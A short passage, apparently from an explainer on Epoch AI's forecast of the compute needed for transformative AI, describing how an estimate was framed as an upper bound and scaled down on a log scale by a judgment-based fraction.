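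Sempere mainly advised presenting the result as an upper bound on compute that depends on the scaling laws continuing to hold. It is an upper bound because a system could transform research without passing for a human author, for instance by learning from checked results instead of imitating papers. Epoch AI tried to allow for this by reducing each estimate's distance from 10^25 operations to five-sevenths of its original size on a log scale, so that a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30. The fraction was a judgment, and the Chinchilla runs contain no evidence about how far the bound exceeds the compute actually needed.
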